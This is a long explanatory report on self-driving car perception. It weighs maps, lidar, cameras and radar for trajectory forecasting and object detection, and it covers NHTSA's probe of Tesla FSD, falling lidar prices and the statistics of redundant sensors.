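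Ettinger and colleagues tested forecasts eight seconds ahead on Waymo's public data set, and the map mattered much more there. They trained versions of one neural network on different sets of inputs. The network had one second of history and made six guesses. In *WOMD-LiDAR*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2023) later ran a stronger model, Wayformer, on the same data set with and without lidar data. The table gives minADE in metres, and each row marked with a plus adds to the inputs in the row above.

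| Model and inputs | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 network, each road user's own movement | 2.63 | 0.73 | 1.86 |
| + interactions with other road users | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| + map | 1.36 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| + traffic signals | 1.34 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Wayformer, same kinds of input | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| + lidar data | 1.09 | 0.54 | 1.06 |

Adding the map to a network that already accounted for interactions cut the prediction error by 19 per cent for vehicles, 15 per cent for pedestrians and 14 per cent for cyclists. The miss rate for vehicles fell from 40 to 26 per cent. The error also fell most for vehicles in absolute terms, by 31 centimetres compared with 11 for pedestrians, as expected given that lanes constrain cars but hardly constrain people on foot.

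When the network had no information about interactions, the map cut the vehicle prediction error by 41 per cent, from 2.63 to 1.54 metres. The map probably helped more in this case because it overlaps with the interaction data. The positions of other cars roughly indicate where the lanes are, so software that tracks those cars already has some of the map's information.

The eight-second horizon probably explains much of the difference from *Argoverse*. A car at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres in three seconds and 80 in eight, so it is more likely to reach a junction, where the map shows its options. Error also grows faster than the horizon. For pairs of interacting vehicles, a basic network without the map had an average error of 0.65 metres over three seconds, 1.66 over five and 4.16 over eight. That more than sixfold increase is close to the square law in the braking example, which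 suggests that drivers' choices cause most of the long-range error.

The map in these tests also held much less data than the full HD map a robotaxi carries. It recorded lanes, road edges, crossings and stop signs as lines and shapes, but left out the dense geometric layer used for localisation, so the gains in the table are not evidence that the layer is useful.

### Adding raw lidar data

Forecasting software normally receives each road user as a box with a position, size and speed, which leaves out posture and gaze direction. Chen, Ge and colleagues therefore had good reason to expect lidar to help, and they added the original lidar readings to more than 100,000 scenes in Waymo's data set. Software extracted features from the readings, and Wayformer, a forecasting model, took those features as an extra input.

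The gain was small. Average error fell by one centimetre for vehicles and two for cyclists, and did not change for pedestrians. The miss rate fell by one percentage point for all three groups. Mean average precision rose from 0.35 to 0.37 for both vehicles and pedestrians. It fell from 0.29 to 0.28 for cyclists, a drop the researchers attributed to noisy lidar points.

The Wayformer experiment is the closest published test of Levandowski's claim about lidar, and it comes from Waymo, the company with the most to gain from a different result. Both versions of the model used tracks that Waymo had already extracted from lidar, so the experiment does not compare a car with lidar to one without it. The offline software that produced those tracks could use later frames as well as earlier ones, which made them very accurate. The experiment shows only that raw lidar added little once such tracks were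 available. The added features also came from software trained to find objects, so they may have lost the details of posture that the researchers hoped to recover.

Ettinger and colleagues did find evidence that the quality of the tracks matters. When they replaced the offline software with an ordinary detector that a car could run while driving, the positions became noticeably less accurate, and they noted that this raises the lowest forecasting error any model can reach. Neither Waymo study tested lidar's value directly by training the same forecaster once on tracks from cameras alone and once on tracks from lidar, then comparing the errors.

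### Forecasting without a stored map

If lane layout improves long forecasts, a car without an HD map needs another source for it. One approach is online mapping, in which the car's software draws the lanes from live sensor data and passes them to the forecaster. Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, tested this on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes, with forecasts three seconds ahead. Their mapping software used only cameras.

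They noticed that mapping software gave no sign of how sure it was of each line. If a parked car hid the kerb, the software might draw the kerb in the wrong place, and the forecaster would treat it as fact. Gu and colleagues had the software attach a measure of doubt to each coordinate of each point on the map, using a bell-like curve called a Laplace distribution:

probability density at v = (1 / 2b) × exp(−|v − μ| / b)

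Here μ is the software's best estimate of the coordinate, and b is larger when that estimate is less certain. The software learned to give larger values of b to points that parked vehicles hid from the cameras, and generally to points further away. Passing these values to the forecaster improved its predictions by up to 15 per cent. The forecaster used a map drawn while driving both with and without these values, so the figure measures the benefit of accounting for uncertainty in such a map. It does not measure how far such a map falls short of an HD map.

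The gain also depends on the forecaster. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that with DenseTNT, one of the two forecasters Gu and colleagues used, earlier methods of passing map uncertainty to the forecaster generally did worse than leaving it out. A new method that also used information about movement improved results in nearly every combination of mapper and forecaster. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) separates uncertainty about a line's position from uncertainty about its type. In its examples, this helped in open areas with unclear lanes, where forecasts otherwise crossed the road edge.

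Other researchers predict movement without a hand-made map. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) identifies two resulting problems: the software has to learn everything about a road user from its past movement, and it has to work out who will react to whom without lanes to guide it. *BEVTraj* (2025) adds that software working only from past tracks infers road edges indirectly, from how other road users move, and that this can fail where the road layout tightly limits movement. Its method aims to replace the hand-made map by giving the software live sensor data arranged as a view from above, so that it still has information about the road.

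*SIPTraj* (2026) describes features from cameras and lidar as effective substitutes for HD maps, though with gaps. According to the paper, earlier software that uses these features extracts the same scene information for every road user, although predictions for a turning car and a pedestrian need different parts of it. The software also does not model the physics of the paths it predicts. HD maps had implicitly supplied some of that structure. Levandowski grouped lidar and HD maps together as crutches, but in this research lidar often helps replace the map.

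### What larger models and more data achieve

Better software has also improved forecasts. In the table above, Wayformer cut the vehicle error from the 2021 network's 1.34 metres to 1.10 metres using the same kinds of input. That is an 18 per cent reduction, about as much as the map contributed.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained 84 models using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model was given five seconds of movement and forecast the next eleven for eight road users at once. The models ranged from 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the researchers compared their results at different amounts of computing.

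The training error followed a power law, falling by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in computing. Extra computing was best used by enlarging the model about 1.5 times as fast as the data. In the researchers' fit, ten times the computing required a model roughly four times as large and nearly three times as many examples. Even so, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computing. The researchers suggested that driving needs more data to cover rare behaviour.

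They also tested whether better forecasts make for better driving. They adapted the models to steer a simulated car for 30 seconds among other vehicles, some of which could react to it. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had in the same situation. The number of failures also fell as the computing grew, whereas earlier studies had often found that a low forecasting error did not lead to good driving.

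A pure power law would let the error keep falling for ever. The data fitted better with a floor added:

error = a × computing^b + floor

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows. The floor might come from the randomness that remains when people, like the pedestrian at the kerb, have not yet decided what to do, from the limited data, or from the narrow set of facts that the perception software passes on. The researchers left the question open. Richer sensor data could still lower the floor if the perception software is the cause, but not if the cause is people's indecision.

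Baniodeh and colleagues also found that Waymo's own car was easier to forecast than other vehicles, which they attributed to the software having complete, noise-free information about it. The car also had a trained driver, who probably drove more predictably than the public, so better information may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the view that accurate measurement improves forecasts.

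The scaling results support Levandowski's belief that prediction would improve mainly through software and data. They do not show that maps are unnecessary, since all 84 models received the road layout and the state of the traffic lights as inputs.

### Where "little gain" is a fair description

Levandowski's description of maps is wrong for predicting vehicles' movements over eight seconds, where the map removed almost a fifth of the error and a third of the misses. He is much closer to right over three seconds, at least on the early *Argoverse* results. For pedestrians, the percentage gain was similar but amounted to 11 centimetres, which would seldom change what a car should do. The gain for cyclists was in between.

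Levandowski's description of lidar fits the extra detail in its raw data, for every kind of road user, when predicting eight seconds ahead. It is much less well supported for lidar's basic job of measuring position and speed, which ought to matter most over the first second or two. His own example was predicting what a neighbouring car would do in the next two seconds, and over that time a speed error of 0.5 metres a second still puts the predicted position off by a metre. Radar, which Pronto's Copilot carried, also measures speed, so a car does not necessarily need lidar to get this benefit.

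Averages also hide the cases that matter most for safety. One person whom the software kept mislabelling as she crossed the road would barely change an average over 100,000 scenes. Ettinger and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing a harder set of scenes, in which two road users affect each other's movements, and scoring both forecasts together. These scenes are the closest the experiments come to the merging that Levandowski's Prius had trouble with. In them, adding the map cut the average error for vehicles from 2.89 to 2.45 metres, but the 2021 network still missed in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent without the map.

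## What does lidar measure that cameras must infer, and what does it cost?

In Waymo's forecasting experiments, the models started from tracks of other road users that lidar had helped to produce. A car without lidar has to get those positions from images. Every point along a single ray of light lands on the same pixel, so a small car nearby and a large one further off can look the same, and software has to work out the distance from other evidence.

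### How software gets distance from images

The oldest method uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same place. Engineers call the shift the disparity and the gap between the cameras the baseline:

distance = focal length × baseline / disparity

The focal length describes how much the lens magnifies. If it is 2,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers 20 pixels at 100 metres. With two cameras 0.3 metres apart, the disparity, or shift in a car's position between the two images, is 12 pixels at 50 metres and 6 pixels at 100 metres.

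Software can't match the two images perfectly, and a small error in the disparity becomes a large error in the distance:

depth error ≈ depth² × disparity error / (focal length × baseline)

Stereo depth error grows with the square of distance because disparity shrinks as distance grows. The same matching error is then a larger fraction of the disparity, and that fraction applies to a longer distance. The table assumes the same two cameras and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel.

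| Distance | Disparity | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 60 pixels | 4 cm |
| 25 m | 24 pixels | 26 cm |
| 50 m | 12 pixels | 1.0 m |
| 100 m | 6 pixels | 4.2 m |
| 200 m | 3 pixels | 17 m |

Lidar's error is a few centimetres and grows little with distance, because timing a long round trip is about as precise as timing a short one. These cameras are therefore as accurate as lidar at 10 metres but far less accurate at 100. Lidar's range is limited because the echo eventually becomes too faint to detect.

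Distance errors also cause errors in estimated speed. In the earlier forecasting example, distance errors of 5 centimetres made the speed wrong by 0.5 metres a second. Stereo errors of a metre at 50 metres would make it wrong by 10 metres a second. Averaging over many frames reduces the error, but the software then takes longer to detect that a car has started to brake.

Moving the cameras further apart, to 1.5 metres, reduces the distance error at 100 metres to about 80 centimetres. But turning one camera by 0.007 degrees shifts its image by a quarter of a pixel, so the software has to keep correcting the cameras' alignment as the car body flexes and warms up.

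A single moving camera can also estimate distance by comparing images from two moments. A car driving at 10 metres a second moves a metre in a tenth of a second, which gives it a longer baseline than the stereo pair had. This works well for roadside buildings but badly for objects straight ahead, which hardly shift sideways in the image as the car approaches. It also requires the object to be stationary. If the vehicle in front matches the camera car's speed, its image doesn't change, and software that treated it as stationary would place it infinitely far away.

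Some decisions don't require a distance measurement. A car 1.8 metres wide covers 72 pixels at 50 metres and 90 pixels at 40 metres, so its image grows by a quarter. If that takes one second and the closing speed stays constant, impact is four seconds away (one second divided by a quarter). The software can calculate this without knowing the car's size or distance.

Neural networks also estimate distance from what they have learned about how things look. A network that recognises a car and estimates its width at 1.8 metres can place it at 100 metres if it is 36 pixels wide in the image. If the car is actually 1.9 metres wide, the true distance is about 106 metres. Other clues include the point where the tyres meet the road, shadows and the sizes of nearby objects.

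Modern systems infer the 3D layout of a scene from several cameras around the car. In one common design, the network estimates how likely each of several possible distances is for each pixel, then spreads the pixel's information along its ray in proportion to those probabilities. It combines the results from all the cameras into a single view from above. Another design starts with candidate positions in space and gathers the matching parts of each image. Both can also use information from earlier frames.

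The stereo formula gives the error for one point seen by one pair of cameras, so it doesn't limit these networks. They can use hundreds of pixels on the same vehicle, many frames and the usual size of cars, and they can estimate distance where only one camera has a view. But no equally simple formula gives their likely error. They are likely to do worst on things unlike their training examples, such as an overturned lorry. Lidar gets an echo from the lorry whether or not any software recognises it. Uber's car in Tempe similarly measured the position of an "unknown object" for seconds before the crash.

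Researchers usually train camera networks on positions that lidar has measured, so a car that drives without lidar may still depend on lidar data for much of its ability to judge distance. Luminar, an American lidar maker, reported that Tesla was its largest lidar customer in the first quarter of 2024.

### How far behind cameras are at finding objects

Benchmarks for 3D object detection test whether software can find each road user and put a box of the right size in the right place. In 2019, the best image-based methods were far behind lidar on KITTI, an early benchmark recorded in Germany. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) narrowed the gap in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* by converting distances estimated from images into a point cloud and running lidar software on it. Accuracy for objects within 30 metres rose from 22 to 74 per cent. They concluded that the earlier gap came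 more from how the software represented the data than from the quality of the distance estimates.

Most later comparisons use nuScenes, the data set on which Gu and colleagues tested online mapping. Its main measure, mean average precision (mAP), rewards software for finding objects without raising false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the real one, and the benchmark averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. An overall score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), combines mAP with five errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

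NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error) over the five errors) / 10

An error greater than 1 counts as 1. When the data set came out, its makers tested a camera method, MonoDIS, and a lidar method, PointPillars. More recent methods include *RoPETR* (2025), which uses only cameras, *LION* (2024), which uses only lidar, and *IS-Fusion* (2024), which uses both. The table gives their scores on the test set, out of 100.

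| Method | Sensors | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS | Cameras | 38.4 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 45.3 |
| RoPETR | Cameras | 70.9 |
| LION | Lidar | 73.9 |
| IS-Fusion | Cameras and lidar | 75.2 |

The gap between cameras and lidar shrank from 7 points to 3. The 2025 camera method also scored 25 points higher than the early lidar method, so six years of better software raised scores far more than the choice of sensor did. That is good evidence for Musk's view that vision had a lot of room to improve.

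It is weaker evidence that lidar has become unnecessary. The benchmark ignores cars more than 50 metres away, which is less than two seconds' travel for Levandowski's truck, and the stereo example suggests that cameras have the most trouble beyond that distance. The overall score also hides errors in position. StreamPETR, the camera method that RoPETR improved, misplaced the objects it found by nearly half a metre on average, compared with about a quarter of a metre for good lidar methods. The benchmark favours lidar in one way by leaving out objects with no lidar or radar points on them, so a camera gets no credit for seeing those objects.

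In *LET-3D-AP* (2022), Hung and colleagues at Waymo measured how much of the gap is due to distance alone by scoring detections with a tolerance for errors along the line of sight. Once the tolerance exceeded 10 per cent of the distance, leading camera methods beat popular lidar methods. For a car 50 metres away, that is 5 metres, which is longer than most cars. So the cameras were good at finding road users and their direction, but poor at estimating their distance. A planner can tolerate some of that error for a distant car in the next lane, but not for one stopped ahead.

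### When each sensor stops working

Benchmark averages come mostly from scenes with reasonable visibility. Each sensor has conditions in which it does much worse.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depend on headlights and street lights | Works normally | Works normally |
| Low sun or headlights | Parts of the image can wash out | Sunlight adds noise and can shorten range | Works normally |
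| Fog, smoke, dust | Contrast drops | Particles scatter the pulses and return false echoes | Loses little |
| Heavy rain and spray | Drops blur the lens | Loses range, and spray looks like an object | Loses some range |
| Dirt on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks part of the view | Thin dirt matters little, thick slush can block it |

Lidar handles darkness and glare best, because it emits its own light and filters out most other wavelengths. Fog affects it much as it affects a camera, because both use waves far smaller than a fog droplet, and the droplets scatter them. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which mostly pass through. Musk was therefore right in 2018 that bad weather hampers lidar too, and his preference for radar at the time made sense, though Tesla later removed radar from its cars.

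### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that can follow a route on city streets. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. CBS News reported that the investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

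One of the four crashes killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona, in late November 2023. According to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m. and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the two helpers, a 71-year-old woman. The police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

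That explanation points to a weakness in supervised driving with cameras, because low sun can blind the system and the human who is supposed to take over at the same time. Lidar would probably have handled the glare better, though nobody has tested that for this crash. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death and said it had changed the cameras on older vehicles.

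In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a suspected defect in the Tesla software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

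Tesla began work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting had solved the glare problem. NHTSA recorded that claim but did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

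In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. The agency asked how far FSD can see in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. It also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA treated ordinary rain and darkness separately, since wipers and headlights can usually deal with them.

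One NHTSA request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, but Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guessed from its title that it "almost certainly" contains analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. Musk told Electrek's editor in messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone.

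Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight questions, including those about photon counting and the radar document. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with and without FSD but has not published it. Tesla also told investigators that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying every relevant crash. The investigation doesn't compare FSD with a similar car that has lidar. Its findings are still strong evidence that a camera-only system can lose track of a vehicle ahead without detecting that its cameras' view is impaired. Lidar would help most with glare,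 one of the three conditions involved, while radar would help with all three.

### What has happened to the price

Levandowski's objection to lidar's price was well founded in 2018. That January, Axios (2018) reported that Velodyne had halved the price of its VLP-16, a 16-laser unit common on test cars, to $4,000. One VLP-16 would have cost four-fifths as much as a Copilot kit. Velodyne's top model cost $85,000, and a rival, Ouster, was offering a 64-laser unit for $12,000.

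| Date | Sensor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Velodyne's top model | $85,000 |
| January 2018 | Ouster, 64 lasers | $12,000 |
| January 2018 | Velodyne VLP-16 | $4,000 |
| November 2020 | Velodyne Velarray H800, for driver assistance | $500 |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX, for driver assistance | $200 |
| April to June 2026 | Average for all Hesai lidars | About $190 |

SAE International's *Velodyne Preps for Volume Lidar* (2021) describes the H800 as a sensor designed for automated mass production. The cheapest lidars now come from China. Hesai, a Shanghai company, began developing a $500 unit in 2022 and struggled to lower the price further, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. It then started making its own lasers, receivers and drivers, the circuits that fire the lasers. The factories were expensive, but the price of the next model, the ATX, fell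 to $200.

Hesai (2026) reported revenue of $126.9 million and shipments of 628,275 lidars for the second quarter of 2026. That is $202 per lidar, which slightly overstates the average price because some of the revenue came from other products. Dolphin Research's *HSAI*, a broker's note, puts the average below 1,300 yuan, or about $190, down 35 per cent from a year earlier. RoboSense, another large Chinese maker, sold 609,000 driver-assistance lidars in 2025 for $159.4 million, or about $260 each, according to Yicai Global's *China’s RoboSense, Hesai Ride Robot Boom as Lidar Sales Shift Beyond Cars*.

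These sensors are not direct replacements for the ones in the first rows of the table. The VLP-16 and Velodyne's top model spin to scan in all directions, while the ATX faces forwards, so a robotaxi would need several ATXs. Still, an ATX has a longer range than a VLP-16 and costs a twentieth as much.

Prices have fallen recently partly because of a price war, which Dolphin Research considered a bigger cause than cheaper technology. They could rise again if weaker suppliers left the market. But Hesai earned net income of $10.4 million in the quarter, with a gross margin of about 40 per cent, so $190 is evidently not below its cost. RoboSense's driver-assistance lidars earned a gross margin of 19 per cent in 2025. The company lost money overall that year, although it made its first quarterly profit in the fourth quarter.

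### Who fitted lidar and who gave it up

Sales grew as prices fell. RoboSense sold about 243,000 lidars for driver assistance in 2023, more than six times as many as the year before, according to its *2023 Annual Report*. Hesai's sales of these lidars rose from about 456,000 in 2024 to 1.38 million in 2025. By early 2026, 40 car brands had chosen Hesai's lidar for more than 160 models, according to Gasgoo's *Hesai lidar wins designation for multiple BAIC models*.

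Lidar is also coming to cheaper cars. In November 2026 Hesai announced an order from Wuling, which sells inexpensive cars in large numbers, and one from Cadillac for a longer-range sensor. Li Auto's L8 and L9, large Chinese family cars, have four Hesai lidars each, according to Longport's *HSAI (Trans): SGI guide raised to 300 mn*, and four are optional on the smaller L6.

Most of these cars are Level 2. Levandowski told Electrek that lidar would only make sense in a driverless vehicle, but Chinese carmakers have since fitted it to more than a million driver-assisted cars a year. They may have done so partly for marketing, since a visible sensor on the roof helps sell a car. Sales figures therefore show that the price is acceptable, but not how many crashes the sensor prevents.

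Carmakers have moved in both directions on lidar. Xpeng, a Chinese company that was among the first to sell cars with lidar, launched its P7+ in late 2024 with cameras and radar but no lidar. Volvo made lidar standard on its electric EX90, then dropped it and ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar in 2025. Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs that had relied on cameras and radar, announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2.

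Lidar suppliers fared worse than the carmakers. SAE International reported that Silicon Valley counts put the number of lidar companies at 80 to 100 before 2020. Quanergy in California and Ibeo in Germany both became insolvent in 2022. Velodyne, whose sensor had dominated the Urban Challenge, merged with Ouster in 2023. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, a month after Volvo's decision became public. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, had already stopped developing its own lidar.

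### What is left of the cost argument

The price of lidar was always a smaller obstacle for driverless taxis than it looked. If a car carried four lidars at $7,500 each, the price Waymo was paying in 2019, and drove 300,000 miles before retirement, the sensors would cost 10 cents a mile. A driver paid $20 an hour and averaging 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile. Even at 2019 prices, the lidars would pay for themselves many times over, provided the car could do without the driver.

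The cost objection was much stronger for assisted vehicles, which still need a driver, but falling lidar prices have removed most of it. A $200 lidar would add 4 per cent to the price of a 2018 Copilot kit. Lidar is still an extra cost because the car needs cameras anyway to read signs and signals, and the lidar also needs wiring, cleaning and computing power to process its data. On a cheap car sold at a thin profit, a few hundred dollars can still determine whether the manufacturer includes it.

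Whether a carmaker can get low prices also depends on where it can buy its lidar. TechInsights' *Automotive Lidar Market Consolidates on China* (2026) projected that Chinese companies would supply 83 per cent of the world's high-resolution car lidars in 2025. The US Defense Department has listed Hesai as a Chinese military company since 2024, which makes it a risky supplier for an American carmaker. TechInsights found that many carmakers were switching to imaging radar, a newer and more detailed type of radar, or fitting lidar only to the cars they build in China.

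## Does a second kind of sensor make a car safer or confuse it?

Lidar now costs a few hundred dollars a unit, so price has become a weaker reason to leave it out of a car. Musk also argues that a second kind of sensor makes a car less safe, because its readings sometimes conflict with the cameras'. Waymo argues that the extra sensor makes the car safer.

### Two chances to notice a pedestrian

Suppose a car's camera software misses 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians it meets, and its lidar software also misses 1 in 10,000. If the two kinds of miss have nothing to do with each other, then

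chance that both miss = p1 × p2 = 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

The multiplication only works if the failures are independent. The formula that always holds is

chance that both miss = p1 × chance that the second misses when the first has missed

Suppose the cameras and the lidar software each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 100 million. If the lidar software instead misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians that the cameras have already missed, which is a hundred times its usual rate, the joint rate is 1 in a million. That is a hundred times worse than the independent figure, but still a hundred times better than either sensor alone.

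A sensor can also report an object that isn't there, which engineers call a ghost. A car that brakes hard for a ghost may be hit from behind. The next table assumes independent errors, with each sensor missing 1 real object in 10,000 and reporting a ghost 1 time in 10,000.

| Rule for braking | Misses a real object | Brakes for a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
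| Two sensors, both must agree | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

With two sensors, each simple rule makes one error very rare and doubles the other. Three sensors and a majority vote reduce both.

### How Mobileye used this to cut test driving

Mobileye's engineers wanted to use the three-sensor vote to solve a testing problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one per billion hours. To demonstrate that rate through road testing alone, a company would need to drive on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, which is what 3.3 million American cars cover in a year. It would have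 to start again if it changed the driving software.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" splits the safety problem into planning and perception. For planning, it proposes formal rules, called responsibility-sensitive safety, that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. A car that follows the rules never causes a crash, provided it perceives its surroundings correctly. For perception errors, the paper proposes three subsystems, built separately on different technologies, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

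They didn't assume perfect independence. They assumed that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would, where c is a constant. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability p at most, then

chance that the vote is wrong ≤ 6 × c × p²

The 6 comes from three possible pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. If c is 1, reaching one error per billion hours requires each subsystem to fail no more than once in about 77,000 hours. A company could therefore test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion, and rerun the same recordings after every update.

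Weast (2020), of Intel and Mobileye, added in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that sensing failures matter only if they would make the car break its safety rules. Missing a vehicle parked on a street the car is not using would not matter.

If only one of the three subsystems detects a pedestrian, the other two outvote it and the car treats the road as safe, a drawback the formula doesn't show. Such misses are rare when errors are independent but would be common in conditions that disable two sensors at once.

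### When sensors fail together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that different sensors fail almost independently because they work on different physical principles. Bad weather hampers cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects can fool radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but they expected the errors to be opposite, with cameras missing objects and lidar mistaking particles in the air for objects. Since their method counts misses and false detections separately, the two sensors would rarely make the same error. This is plausible in light fog, but in heavy rain lidar also loses range, so both sensors can miss the same distant car.

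A more general objection comes from Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They wrote the joint failure rate of two equally good subsystems in terms of the correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together:

chance that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

When p is small, the first term dominates unless ρ is tiny. With ρ at 0.01, redundancy cuts the testing needed by a factor of about 100, however good the subsystems are. Mobileye's target would then take roughly 10 million hours. This is hard to see from the constant c, which has to grow as sensors improve if the correlation stays the same. In the pedestrian example, c is 100. If each sensor improved to 1 miss in 10 million and the lidar still missed 1 per cent of what the cameras missed, c would be 100,000.

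Two systems' errors could well remain correlated, because some cases, such as a badly written letter, are hard for any system. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and found a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Giving the two networks different training data, designs and starting values lowered it only to 0.58. Each network got about 10 per cent of letters wrong, so at that correlation, when one failed, the other also failed about 62 per cent of the time.

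Gottschalk and colleagues got more encouraging results from experiments with stand-ins for different sensors. When the networks looked at three-dimensional digits from different directions, their errors became less correlated than with the other methods, though not by enough to deliver the savings in testing. The researchers cautioned that these results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. Still, the experiments undermine the habit of assuming that subsystems fail independently. Showing that two subsystems almost never fail together takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts that splitting the tests between redundant channels can save effort, but requires engineers to verify independence or account for the dependence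 in their statistics.

Extra sensors also don't protect against a fault in software that they share, as the Tempe crash showed. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted faults in the three kinds of sensor by cause (hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination) and found that nobody had systematically catalogued how different kinds of fault interact. Without such work, the 1 per cent in the pedestrian example is a guess, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

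### Musk's objection

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive called for self-driving cars to use several kinds of sensor. Musk replied on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", according to Stocktwits. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked. He said this ambiguity increased risk and was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways.

*Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) reports that Waymo began offering some users driverless freeway rides on 12 November, less than three months after the highway claim. Waymo's fifth-generation system has five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. Conflicting sensors evidently don't prevent a car from driving on the freeway, although they could still cause errors there.

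Musk also said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers tried to persuade him to keep radar and that he overruled them.

A poor second sensor can leave a car worse off if the only choices are to brake when either sensor reports an object or to brake when both do. Suppose an older, coarse radar reports an object that isn't there 1 time in 100, perhaps because of a metal sign, and the cameras do so 1 time in 10,000. Under the first rule, the car will brake for nothing about a hundred times as often as it would with cameras alone. The second rule fixes that, but then the car misses every object the radar misses.

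But the argument that a second sensor confuses the car depends on the radar being poor and the rule for resolving conflicts between sensors being crude. Musk's own view that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that such conflicts are dangerous in themselves.

### What the software does with a conflict

Combining data from several sensors is called fusion, and engineers do it at different stages. In late fusion, such as Mobileye's vote, separate software for each sensor produces a list of objects, and a further step merges the lists. In early fusion, a single neural network takes in the data from all the sensors and produces one list. Many systems fall in between. Waymo's has a separate encoder for each kind of sensor. The encoders turn raw readings into compact numerical descriptions, which the network merges into one view.

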